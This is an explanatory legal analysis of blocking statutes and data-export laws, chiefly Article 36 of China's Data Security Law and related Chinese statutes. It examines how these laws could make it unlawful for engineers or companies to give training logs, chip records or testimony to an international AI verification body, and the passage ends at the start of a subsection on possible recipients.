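# Blocking statutes and data-export laws that make it unlawful to give evidence to a foreign or international AI verification body

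## What these laws forbid, and what an AI verifier would ask for

A blocking statute is a law that forbids people from complying with a foreign legal demand, or supplying information for it, except through channels their own government has approved. Britain passed one in 1964 and a stronger one in 1980, France passed its own in 1968, and China has built a wider set of rules since 2018. Some of the Chinese rules also stop certain data from leaving the country, whoever the recipient is. These laws bind companies and their staff, so a shipping line or an engineer who answers a foreign regulator's letter can face a fine at home, and under some statutes prison.

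Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit the development of dangerous AI systems. Most of these proposals need a verification body to check whether the parties comply, and that body would depend on evidence from the places it checks. Suppose an engineer gives it a genuine training log, the record a computing cluster keeps of a model's training run, and the log reveals a run above the agreed limit. In a country with one of these laws, the engineer may have committed an offence. The rules generally depend on who receives the material or where it goes, so it does not help the engineer that the log is accurate or exposes a breach.

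No AI verification body exists as of December 2026, so no court or ministry has applied these laws to one. How they would apply has to be inferred from the wording of the statutes and from disputes over freight rates, cartels, securities fraud and subsidies.

### Three kinds of rule

A handover ban forbids giving information to a particular kind of recipient, usually a foreign authority, without permission from the competent authority, the national office whose approval the law requires. Under Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), for example, nobody in China may give data stored there to an overseas judicial or law enforcement body without approval. Article 36 does not restrict giving the same data to a foreign customer.

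An export rule restricts certain data from leaving the country, whoever receives it. China, for example, requires a security assessment before the export of "important data", its legal category for data whose leak could harm national security or the public interest. The rule applies even when a Shanghai company sends important data to its own subsidiary in Singapore and no authority has requested it.

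A non-assistance order is an official declaration that no one may carry out or help with a named foreign measure. The prohibition applies only once the government issues the order. On 19 August 2026, China's Ministry of Justice issued one about the European Union's investigation of JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, under EU rules on foreign subsidies. According to *State Council Decree 835*, a note on the case by the law firm CMS, the order targeted demands for information about activities inside China, not the investigation itself, and did not specify which demands it covered.

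Secrecy law protects particular information, such as a weapon design or a trade secret, whoever asks for it. A handover ban can apply even to information that isn't secret. A data centre's electricity bill may not be secret, but a manager in China would still need approval under Article 36 of the Data Security Law to send it to a foreign prosecutor. Article 53 of the same law refers data involving state secrets to the separate secrets law, though one document can fall under both. The distinction matters for an AI agreement because the usual remedy for worries about secrecy, a promise that inspectors will keep what they see confidential, does not lift a handover ban.

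### Why states made them

The oldest of these laws, the French blocking statute, came out of a dispute over shipping. Under the Bonner Act of October 1961, American authorities demanded information from foreign shipowners whose vessels called at US ports, including freight rates that the owners regarded as commercial secrets. Yvon (1968), in *Rapport sur le projet de loi relatif à la communication de documents*, reported to the French Senate on the bill that became the statute, and called the American procedure a disguised way of restoring privileges for a nation's own fleet.

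His report also explains why the French state threatened its own shipowners with prison in order to protect them. In 1967 the US Federal Maritime Commission had brought a case against a group of foreign shipping lines. Yvon concluded from it that the Bonner Act had to yield to the Fifth Amendment, which he read as barring anyone from compelling a person to act to his own detriment. He therefore expected French owners who could point to severe punishment at home to be safe from prosecution in the United States. American judges have since been harder to persuade than he hoped.

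The dispute widened from 1945 onward, as US courts applied American competition law to agreements that foreign companies had made abroad, if these affected the American market. Successful plaintiffs could collect several times their loss. In the 1970s the American company Westinghouse sought evidence in Britain from uranium producers for use in US litigation, and the British Attorney-General intervened before the House of Lords to present the government's objections. Britain passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act in 1980. According to the 1981 journal article *Blocking Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*, the act gave ministers wider powers to forbid compliance with foreign orders that damaged British trading interests, barred enforcement of foreign awards of multiple damages, and let British firms sue to recover the part of such awards that exceeded the plaintiff's loss. Blocking laws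 also limited the information that reached the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as Nakata describes in *The SEC and Foreign Blocking Statutes*.

Beginning in 2018, the motive broadened from trade to data in general. In March 2018 the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which obliges communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control even if they store it abroad. That October, China adopted a law that forbids people in the country to give evidence to foreign criminal authorities without approval. Its Data Security Law came into force in September 2021, and Decree 835, the State Council regulation behind the JD.com declaration, followed in April 2026. Governments now defend blocking and data-export laws by appealing to data sovereignty, the claim that a state should control the data held on its territory. The scope has grown accordingly. The French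 bill of 1968 covered documents on sea transport that a minister would define by order, whereas Article 36 of China's Data Security Law covers any data stored in the country.

### The approved channels

Blocking statutes usually allow disclosure when the request passes through the government, and two procedures carry most such requests.

Mutual legal assistance is the state-to-state procedure for obtaining evidence held in another country, chiefly for criminal cases. A prosecutor who wants a foreign company's records sends the request to a central office in their own government rather than to the company, and that office forwards it to its counterpart abroad. The counterpart checks the request against the treaty and its own law, has local police or a local court collect the material, and sends it back. It can refuse, typically on the ground that the request would harm the country's sovereignty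 or security. An answer commonly takes months. The United States and China signed a mutual legal assistance agreement in 2000. The first sentence of Article 36 describes China's part in the procedure, in which the competent authorities handle foreign requests for data under treaties and Chinese law, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity.

The Hague Evidence Convention of 1970 covers civil and commercial cases, and its members include the United States, France, Britain and China. A court in one country sends a letter of request to a designated authority in another, where judges take the evidence by their own methods, with the same powers of compulsion they have in a domestic case. The convention bridged a difference between legal systems. In much of continental Europe, collecting evidence is a judge's task, so a foreign lawyer who questions even a willing witness may be performing an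 official act without authority. A state may refuse a letter that it considers a threat to its sovereignty or security. It may also declare under Article 23 that it will not execute letters seeking pre-trial discovery of documents, the broad exchange of papers before an American trial.

An AI verification body would fit neither channel well. Only a judicial authority can send a letter of request under the Hague Evidence Convention, and the evidence must be for judicial proceedings that have begun or are contemplated. Mutual legal assistance serves prosecutors. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre has no case before any court, and a training run could finish long before a reply came back. On this reading, an AI agreement would need its own treaty route through which national law permits disclosure under that agreement.

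### What a verifier would collect

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Most of them would require somebody to hand over records or testimony. The table lists a selection of the measures, with the number of proposals that include each.

| Evidence | What it would show | Proposals, of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location registry | Where AI chips are | 7 |
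| Observations by on-site inspectors | What is installed and running in a data centre | 7 |
| Chip production records | New chips, followed from the factory | 6 |
| Compute usage reports | How much computing an operator has used | 5 |
| Power consumption data | Electricity use that may reveal a large facility | 5 |
| Whistleblower reports | Violations known to staff | 5 |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Undeclared sites or projects | 4 |
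| Cryptographic proof of training | That a declared run took place as described | 4 |
| Re-running of declared workloads | Whether the declared code and data give the declared result | 3 |

A state that joined would first declare its chips and data centres, and inspectors would then check the declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Chip records, meaning records of a chip's make, serial number, owner, location or use, matter because public information is incomplete. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten cite, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15% of the chips.

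The verifier would need training logs for the next step, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. An operator keeps a registry of what its chips have done, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. For example, a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier has confirmed logs for 7 million of them, it still has to consider what could have been trained with the other 200,000. To confirm a log, the verifier might repeat part of the run in a data centre that both sides trust, which also requires the code and the training data. Verifying rules on how companies deploy their models would also require inference logs, which record how a finished model is used and may contain users' personal data.

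Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips that log their activity, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. They expect that a determined state could get around the chip and device layers until research has advanced considerably, and they consider the layers that rely on personnel the most readily available. An early verification body would therefore depend heavily on employees who talk and companies that hand over documents, and blocking statutes threaten both. Some technical designs would send out far less data, but they need equipment that mostly does not exist yet.

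The proposals are less definite about who would receive the evidence, which matters because a handover ban depends on the recipient. Scher and Thiergart write of international inspectors, but they also suggest reading their report as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments would check on each other. In that case the log would go to a rival state. Under the intelligence layer it would go to a spy agency, and the employee who supplied it would also risk prosecution under espionage law. It is less clear whether handover bans like Article 36 cover an international inspectorate, since they were written with foreign courts and investigators in mind.

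Koopmanschap and Barten limit their taxonomy to technical feasibility and do not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty frictions. That is reasonable for a technical paper, but some of the measures they count would require people to break the law in at least one major AI country, unless the authorities there approved. Baker and colleagues address two related problems, the theft of confidential information and state suppression of whistleblowers. They also note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or as grounds for presuming that the party has broken the substantive rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Blocking statutes weaken that presumption, because a company that withholds a log may be hiding a training run or may simply be obeying its own country's law. A government that meant to cheat could also use its own statute as an excuse.

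### Where the diplomacy stands

No agreement in force calls for any of this evidence. The nearest thing to one came at the Washington summit in September 2026, where Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents, according to both governments' statements as reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and meant to make rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that they come with no enforcement or verification mechanism. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the incident channel was not yet operational in mid-November.

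The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters the next day that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what these would contain or when negotiations would start. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with that.

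Few observers expect inspections soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that red lines and limits on releasing models might enter the US-China dialogue once trust has gradually been built, and that any work on international regulation should proceed separately.

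Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Britain takes over the G20 presidency there, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to conclude an AI safety "pact" at its summit in Manchester in November 2027. The pact would need American and Chinese consent, and according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, few people know what form it would take.

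## China's ban on giving stored data to foreign courts and enforcement bodies

Article 36 of the Data Security Law is probably the Chinese rule that an AI verification body would encounter most often, because it applies to every kind of data and is not limited to criminal cases. It forbids a handover only if the person, the data, the place of storage and the recipient all fall within its terms. Other laws may still forbid handovers that fall outside Article 36.

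### Who and what the ban covers

The ban applies to organisations and individuals in China, whatever their nationality. It therefore covers a Canadian engineer at a data centre in Guizhou and the Chinese subsidiary of an American company. Zhou, Li and Chen, of the Chinese law firm Global Law Office, note in *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?* (2021) that neither earlier draft specified the person's location. They suspect that legislators added it because China would struggle to punish people abroad. An engineer who has moved to Singapore therefore probably falls outside Article 36. Article 2 of the same law could still apply to her, since it allows China to pursue data handling abroad that harms its national security or public interest.

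Article 3 defines data as any record of information, "in electronic or other form" in the wording of DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), so a training log, a paper delivery note for a crate of chips and a photograph of server racks all count. *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of All Data*, an analysis by the law firm Jones Day, concludes that the ban appears to cover all data, not only sensitive categories such as important data. The law's text makes no exception for trivial or already public material.

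The definition of data seems to leave out what people remember. An engineer who tells an inspector from memory that a run lasted 40 days has passed on information but no record, so on a literal reading Article 36 does not apply. Reading the same figure aloud from a screen comes much closer to providing data. If the inspector takes notes in China, those notes are a record stored there, and taking them to a foreign enforcement body could need approval. This is an inference from the definition, and no court has ruled on it.

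"Stored in China" means stored on the mainland, so the ban does not cover data on a server in Hong Kong or a rented cluster in Malaysia, even if the company that trained the model has its head office in Hangzhou. Zhou and colleagues think Article 36 does not generally cover data generated in China but collected directly on servers abroad. Their example is the whistleblower-reporting software many multinationals use, which often runs on foreign servers. By the same reasoning, an employee in Shanghai who types an account into a web form hosted abroad may not breach Article 36. She probably would if she attached a log copied from a company server and the form belonged to a foreign enforcement body. A company could in principle avoid the ban by moving its servers out of the country, but other rules require some data to stay.

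It is harder to tell how the ban applies to a copy that has already left China. Once a Shanghai subsidiary has sent a file to its head office in California, the file is stored in both countries. Zhou and colleagues advise that the company would still need Chinese approval before passing the file to a foreign authority, at least if an investigation was in prospect when the file left China. If a foreign parent reads Chinese servers remotely and hands over the data itself, they say the subsidiary's liability would depend on whether it controlled the data, knew of the handover and agreed to it. They expect that a subsidiary that runs the servers would naturally be assumed to have been involved. An American developer that pulled logs from a data centre in China for a verifier could therefore expose local staff to liability for merely giving it access.

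Zhou and colleagues read "judicial or law enforcement" broadly, to include US state and federal courts, the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission. On that reading, an office that enforces export controls on AI chips would also qualify. Jones Day finds it less clear whether the ban applies when a private opponent in a lawsuit demands documents under a foreign court's rules, because the data goes to a company first and to the court only later. It is an open question whether the phrase covers an international inspectorate.

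### How the ban widened in drafting

The first public draft of the Data Security Law, released in July 2020, was milder. According to WilmerHale (2020), Article 33 required anyone holding data stored in China to report a foreign law enforcement body's request for it to the competent authority, and allowed them to provide the data after receiving permission. Bird & Bird's *China's long awaited draft Data Security Law released* adds that this was subject to China's international treaties. The draft set no penalty for ignoring the procedure.

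The second draft, of April 2021, added foreign courts to the recipients and set fines for unapproved handovers, up to 1 million yuan for organisations and 20,000 yuan for the responsible individuals. However, its Article 35 still depended on a demand, applying where a foreign judicial or law enforcement agency required access to data in China (WilmerHale, 2021).

The final text of June 2021 dropped that condition, so a person can break the law without anyone having asked for the data. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a company that discloses possible bribery to American prosecutors in the hope of leniency. They think that even a financial filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission would need prior approval if it contained data stored in China. Similarly, an AI developer accused of exceeding a compute limit might want to clear its name by releasing its logs, but it would need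 the same approval to volunteer them to a foreign enforcement body as a company would need to answer a subpoena.

The first draft of the article made the duty to obtain approval subject to any treaty on access to data. In the final text, treaties guide the Chinese authorities when they handle foreign requests, but the sentence that binds companies and individuals mentions only approval. On that wording, a company could not rely solely on an AI agreement that China had signed to hand over its chip records. It would still need official approval, unless the agreement or a Chinese law implementing it gave that approval in advance.

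At the same time, the legislators raised the maximum fines from the second draft, fivefold for organisations and 25-fold for individuals. When the penalty clause first appeared, Borak reported in the South China Morning Post article *China to punish data exports to overseas courts* that it would fine Chinese companies but also shield them from foreign pressure. Yvon had hoped the French bill would provide the same protection.

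### The fines, and the employee who acts alone

Article 48 sets the penalties. For an ordinary breach, the authorities give a warning and may add a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. They may also fine the managers directly in charge and other directly responsible staff 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each. If the breach has serious consequences, the main fine rises to between 1 million and 5 million yuan, and the fines for individuals rise to between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan. The authorities may then also suspend the business or revoke its licence, which would matter far more to a large cloud company than a fine of 5 million yuan (about $770,000 at the 2021 exchange rate Jones Day used).

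The law does not define "serious consequences". Zhou and colleagues expect the phrase to cover harm to national security or the public interest. Evidence that persuaded other governments that China had broken an AI agreement could plausibly qualify, so the most useful disclosures might carry the heaviest fines. Zhou and colleagues also list the staff most at risk, including IT managers, data protection officers, legal or compliance heads, and any senior manager who makes the final decision to release data.

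This scheme fits a whistleblower badly because it is designed for cases in which a company provides the data and its staff carry out the decision. Article 36 binds individuals in their own right, and the English text from the National People's Congress applies the main fine to "whoever" provides data without approval. Read literally, this means that an engineer who sends a log to a foreign enforcement body on her own initiative is the violator and faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If her employer had sent the same log on her advice, she would face a tenth of that.

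Zhou and colleagues describe the larger fine as one for organisations, which would leave the lone engineer on the lower scale or on none. The wording of Article 45, which covers failures of data security, supports the harsher reading because it expressly puts individuals who process data on the same scale as organisations. However, China's Administrative Penalty Law requires a penalty to fit the seriousness of the act, and the fine for an ordinary breach is optional, so the authorities could stop at a warning. No published decision settles the question.

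The employer can avoid punishment more easily, because Article 33 of the Administrative Penalty Law exempts a party that can prove it was not at fault. A company that had forbidden staff to release logs, restricted access and trained people on the rule could argue that it did all it could. AI companies in China therefore have a legal reason to tighten the controls that make whistleblowing difficult.

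These are all administrative penalties, which a regulator imposes without a criminal trial. Article 52 of the Data Security Law leaves crimes to other statutes. The most likely charges against someone who gave data to an AI verifier would be illegally providing state secrets or intelligence to recipients abroad (Article 111 of the Criminal Law) or espionage (Article 110).

### Overlapping bans in other laws

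The Data Security Law is one of several Chinese statutes that ban giving information to foreign bodies. Article 177 of the Securities Law, for example, restricts giving documents about securities business to recipients abroad. The table compares the four bans most relevant to evidence about AI and lists their maximum fines.

| Law | Who must comply | What they may not give without approval | To whom | Fine set by the law |
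|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law (2021), Article 36 | Organisations and individuals in China | Any data stored in China | Foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies | 5 million yuan; 500,000 for responsible staff |
| Personal Information Protection Law (2021), Article 41 | Personal information processors | Personal information stored in China | Foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover; 1 million for responsible staff |
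| International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law (2018), Article 4 | Institutions, organisations and individuals in China | Evidence and assistance in criminal matters | Foreign countries | None |
| Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law (2026), Article 25 | Institutions, organisations and individuals in China | Evidence, data and related assistance | Institutions, organisations and individuals abroad | None specific to the ban |

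Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law is almost a copy of Article 36, which binds any organisation or individual. In the English text published by Prighter, however, Article 41 binds a "personal information processor", meaning whoever decides why and how to process the information. At an AI company this is normally the company, so an engineer who follows instructions is not a processor. An engineer who copies user records to expose her employer might become one, because she has chosen her own purpose.

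The Personal Information Protection Law would matter for inference logs and for staff lists that a verifier wanted for choosing interviewees. Its penalties are much heavier than those for other data. In serious cases, Article 66 lets the authorities fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, and bar responsible individuals from senior posts for a time. A single handover could breach both this law and the Data Security Law, but the Administrative Penalty Law allows only one fine for the same act, under whichever law sets the higher one. Including personal data in a log could therefore expose an operator to the higher fine, so operators have good reason to remove that data before applying for approval.

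Article 4 of the International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law dates from October 2018, before Article 36. It forbids handing over evidence and giving the other forms of help that the law lists, so it covers more acts than Article 36, which concerns only the provision of data. For example, it would cover a witness statement from memory, which Article 36 seems to miss. But the law concerns criminal cases, so it would apply only if, say, American prosecutors charged someone with smuggling chips in breach of an agreement's limits. Zhou and colleagues recall that many lawyers at the time thought the law was weak because it sets no penalty of its own. Zhou and colleagues saw the fines in the Data Security Law as the legislators' response.

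The newest of the four is the Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress gave it a first reading on 25 August 2026 and took public comments until 26 September. Xinhua's *China passes law to prevent, punish cross-border corruption* (2026) reported its adoption on 6 November, and it took effect the same day. Article 26 of the August draft, which Li, Chen and colleagues translated into English in *China Unveils New Draft Law to Crack Down Cross-Border Corruption* (2026), forbade people in China to give "evidence, materials or other relevant assistance" to anyone abroad without consent. In the final law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国反跨境腐败法* (2026), the clause became Article 25 and also covers data.

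Unlike Article 36, the clause does not limit the recipients to courts and enforcement bodies, so taken alone it could seem to forbid almost any help to anyone outside the country. The paragraph before it, which deals with foreign requests for help in corruption cases, suggests a narrower meaning. National Law Review's *China Enacts Landmark Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law* reads it as a limit on help to overseas corruption investigations. Arnold & Porter's *China Issues Draft Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law* (2026), a law firm's note on the August text, saw foreign government agencies such as the US Department of Justice as the main target.

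On the narrower reading, the law would rarely affect an AI verifier except in cases of bribery. The law's definition of cross-border corruption includes bribing officials of public international organisations, and an international AI inspectorate would probably be such an organisation. If a data centre operator paid an inspector to overlook a hall of undeclared chips, the inspectorate could not investigate the bribe inside China without consent, and local employees could not give it the payment records. This would be true whether or not the inspectorate counted as a law enforcement body.

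Article 25 provides for blocking measures and for legal liability under other laws, but sets no fine itself. According to *当“长臂”遇上“反制* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, the law creates no new corruption offences, and its more general provisions depend on other statutes to take effect. Under Article 39, anyone punished for violating the law receives an entry in their credit record.

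By contrast, these laws protect people who report to the Chinese authorities. Article 28 of the corruption law promises confidentiality, protection and rewards to people who report corruption, and Article 12 of the Data Security Law obliges departments to protect those who complain of breaches of that law. An engineer who found an illegal training run could take the evidence to a Chinese ministry without breaching Article 36. This may be of little use to an agreement between rival states, because the Chinese government could have ordered the run itself.

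### Getting approval

The Data Security Law does not name the office that grants approval or set an application form, deadline or test for the decision. In 2021 both Jones Day and Zhou and colleagues expected implementing rules to fill these gaps. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, find that the approving regulator is still not clearly identified. They infer from rules for particular industries that an applicant would deal with one or more of its sector regulator, the Ministry of Justice, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet and data regulator).

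For a data centre, the sector regulator would most likely be the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, though that is also an inference. A company could therefore get a favourable answer from one office and still not know whether another had to agree. No provision treats silence as consent, so a company that received no reply to its application could not lawfully proceed.

Jones Day infers from the reference to reciprocity in Article 36 that the authorities would consider how the requesting country has treated Chinese requests. Reciprocity could work between the United States and China if each wanted to see the other's logs. An international verification body holds no data that China wants in return, so it would have to rely on a treaty. People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China has ratified the agreement establishing the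 World AI Cooperation Organization. That ratification does not in itself approve any particular release of data.

Zhou and colleagues advise companies preparing an application to filter out sensitive data, cut the material to the minimum they can justify, and assess whether its release could harm national security or other people's interests. This is sensible advice for a bribery case, where a few contracts may be enough, but it suits compute accounting poorly. If an operator removes the entries for a sensitive project that used 500,000 chip-hours, the verifier cannot tell that project from a forbidden training run.

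Zhou and colleagues report that companies applied, formally and informally, under the 2018 law to submit material to foreign authorities, and that enforcement relied on companies coming forward rather than on punishing them afterwards. They expected the fines in the Data Security Law to lead to more visible cases.

As of December 2026, no Chinese authority is known to have punished a company or individual under Article 48 of the Data Security Law for handing over data without approval. The closest known case is an investigation that Jones Day described in 2021. That July, before the law took effect in September, the Cyberspace Administration and other authorities began investigating a large Chinese technology company over, among other things, data it had provided to foreign authorities. They also ordered its apps removed from Chinese app stores. The description matches Didi, the ride-hailing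 company that had just listed its shares in New York. The Cyberspace Administration fined Didi about 8 billion yuan in July 2022, but the violations it made public concerned the collection and handling of personal information.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that a breach would go unpunished. Chinese regulators do not publish every penalty, and cautious companies may have kept their data in China on their lawyers' advice. The first operator to ask for permission to show its logs to an AI verifier would have little precedent to follow, and a training run of a few months could end before the offices involved agreed on which of them should handle the request.

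## Whether a treaty inspectorate counts as a foreign enforcement body

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law and Article 41 of its Personal Information Protection Law both restrict handing data to "foreign judicial or law enforcement" bodies. An AI verification body would not be a court, so these restrictions cover it only if it is both "foreign" and a "law enforcement" body. No Chinese court or ministry is known to have ruled on whether either term applies to an international organisation, so the arguments rest on the wording and on how officials have read similar words elsewhere.

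A company has few defences left if the inspectorate counts as a foreign enforcement body. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Applying China's Personal Information Protection Law to U.S. Discovery Requests* describes the ban in Article 41 as categorical, and finds that Article 13(3), which lifts other requirements of the law, makes no exception to it.

### The argument that an inspectorate falls outside

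The argument's first premise is that an international organisation is not an institution of a foreign country. The Chinese word for "foreign" in Article 36, *waiguo*, literally means "outside country". An inspectorate that China had helped found and had a vote in would not belong to any outside country.

English versions of China's Data Security Law differ on this point. In the sentence that binds companies and individuals, DigiChina's translation refers to institutions "of foreign countries", while the official English text, reproduced in China Justice Observer's *Data Security Law of China* (2021), refers to "foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities". The Chinese phrase is the same in both sentences of the article and could have either meaning. The first sentence also cites reciprocity, a principle for dealings between states, which favours the narrower reading, "of foreign countries".

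Other Chinese laws further support this reading because they contain wider terms that legislators could have used. One is *jingwai*, usually translated as "overseas", which means beyond the border of mainland China and so covers a Hong Kong regulator, even though that regulator is not foreign. Another is "international organisation", which does not appear in the Data Security Law.

| Provision | Whom it names | Does it reach a treaty organisation? |
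|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law (2021), Article 36 | Foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies | Disputed |
| Data Security Law (2021), Article 46 | Anyone overseas who receives important data | Yes, if based overseas |
| International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law (2018), Articles 4 and 67 | A foreign state and, by extension, "relevant international organisations" | Yes, in criminal matters |
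| Criminal Law, Article 111 | Overseas institutions, organisations and individuals | Yes, if based overseas |
| Foreign Relations Law (2023), Article 2 | Other countries, and separately the United Nations and other international organisations | Yes, by name |
| Decree 834 (2026), Article 14 | Foreign countries, regions or international organisations | Yes, by name |
| Decree 835 (2026), Article 3 | Foreign states | Not by name, but China has applied it to the European Union |
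| Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law (2026), Article 25 | Institutions, organisations and individuals abroad | Yes, if based overseas |

The best evidence is in the Data Security Law. In the Chinese text from the National People's Congress, Article 46 punishes anyone who unlawfully provides important data "overseas", whoever receives it. For Article 36 of the same law, legislators chose the narrower word "foreign" and limited the kind of body it covers.

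The 2018 law on criminal cases points the same way. In the NPC Standing Committee's official English text, *Law of the People's Republic of China on International Mutual Legal Assistance* (2018), the ban names "a foreign state" as the recipient. Article 67 then applies the law, with the necessary changes, to criminal assistance between China and "relevant international organisations". That clause would be unnecessary if "a foreign state" already included them. The Data Security Law, passed less than three years later, has no equivalent clause.

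Decree 834, the State Council's 2026 regulation on supply chain security, separates the categories even more finely. *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, a guide by the law firm Zhong Lun, translates Article 14 as allowing countermeasures against "foreign countries, regions, or international organizations", and Article 15 as dealing with foreign organisations and individuals that cut off normal trade. A summary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) lists the same groups. The drafters evidently distinguished international organisations from foreign ones.

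Another argument is that an AI inspectorate would not be doing law enforcement, which usually means applying rules to a person or company and imposing consequences for a breach. The inspectorate would check whether a state had kept its promise. If it found 12,000 chips in a data centre where the state had declared 10,000, it would report the difference to the member governments, which would decide what to do. The data centre's operator would not be a party to the treaty, and the inspectors could not fine it or close it down.

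### The argument that it falls inside

The textual comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. The State Council issued Decree 834 five years after the legislature passed the Data Security Law, so the decree's wording is weak evidence of what the legislators meant in 2021. The legislators may also have left out international organisations because they were thinking of American prosecutors and no international organisation was then asking Chinese companies for data.

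Chinese drafters also have a more exact term for "foreign state", *waiguo guojia*, which adds the word for "state". They used it in Decree 835 and in the 2025 rules implementing the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which list foreign states, organisations and individuals. Article 36 uses only *waiguo*, which can be an adjective meaning "not Chinese". On that reading, an inspectorate with headquarters in Geneva and a mostly foreign staff could count as a foreign body even though no single country owned it.

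The claim that inspection is not law enforcement can also be challenged. Chinese administrative practice treats inspection as a form of law enforcement, so a fire officer who checks a factory and finds nothing wrong has still enforced the law. An AI inspector who enters a data centre, demands its records and writes down discrepancies does much the same work. The broad reading by Zhou and colleagues covers any part of the US executive branch, which would include agencies that never prosecute anyone.

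Their reading is advice to multinational clients, whom they tell to interpret the law conservatively until implementing rules appear. It also concerns the agencies of a single government, and a treaty organisation is not such an agency, even if "law enforcement" is read broadly. Under that broad reading, though, the defence depends almost entirely on the word "foreign".

A practical objection is that data given to a joint body may reach its member states. If the inspectorate's rules entitle every member to see the raw logs, an operator in Guizhou that uploads a log knows that the US government will receive it, perhaps including the office that enforces American chip export controls. Zhou and colleagues consider that a Chinese company would probably breach Article 36 by giving data to a foreign authority, whether directly or through a foreign entity. Their example is a corporate group in which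 a subsidiary passes files to its parent, but the same reasoning applies to any intermediary that the company knows will forward the data.

This objection could be considerably weaker if the inspectorate kept the logs itself and told members only whether each site had passed, because no foreign authority would then receive the stored data. However, even a short report might contain figures copied from the logs, and an inspector on loan from a foreign security agency might still be working for that agency.

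The 2018 law on criminal cases suggests what safeguards Chinese officials would expect. Under Article 18, a foreign state needs approval from the competent Chinese authority to use Chinese evidence in a different case. The article would not bind an AI inspectorate, but a treaty without a similar control on reuse would give Beijing a reason to treat the inspectorate as a way for member states to obtain evidence.

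The most telling official evidence is China's application of Decree 835 to the European Union in 2026. The decree covers measures by "foreign states", and Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) describes them as actions taken by "a foreign country". The EU is an international organisation with 27 member states. Even so, in May the Ministry of Justice declared that the European Commission's inquiries into Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, fell under the decree, and in August it made a similar declaration about JD.com. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, said the Nuctech decision was based on the decree.

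The State Council issued two decrees within about a week of each other, and only one names international organisations. The ministry applied the other one to the EU, which seems to defeat the claim that Chinese officials will always distinguish states from international organisations. *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* (Mei, 2026) sets out the ministries' public grounds, which concern the breadth of the Commission's demands and the burden on Chinese banks. None of them explains why the EU counts as a foreign state. If officials can read *waiguo guojia* broadly enough to include the EU, they can read the looser *waiguo* in Article 36 at least as broadly.

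The EU, however, is an unusual organisation because the Commission enforces rules that bind companies directly and, as Mei notes, can fine those that refuse to supply information. This makes it much more like a national regulator than an inspectorate whose powers depend on the host state's consent. The decree is also separate from the Data Security Law. According to CMS, Article 19 of the decree allows the rules on data security and judicial assistance to apply in parallel, so a finding under the decree does not settle who counts as a recipient under Article 36 of the Data Security Law.

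The clearest lesson of the EU cases is that consent matters. Roberts, Zhang and Ke (2026), in *New rules on supply chain security and measures to counter extraterritorial jurisdiction*, expect China to respond in the same way to other foreign regulators that demand data located in China without a genuine connection to the matter. A treaty that China had signed would supply that connection. Article 4 of the decree, as published in Xinhua's *Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), mentions treaties as a way to resolve competing claims of jurisdiction.

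### Four possible recipients

Under Article 36, whether an engineer at a data centre in Guizhou may hand over a training log from a company server without approval depends on who receives it.

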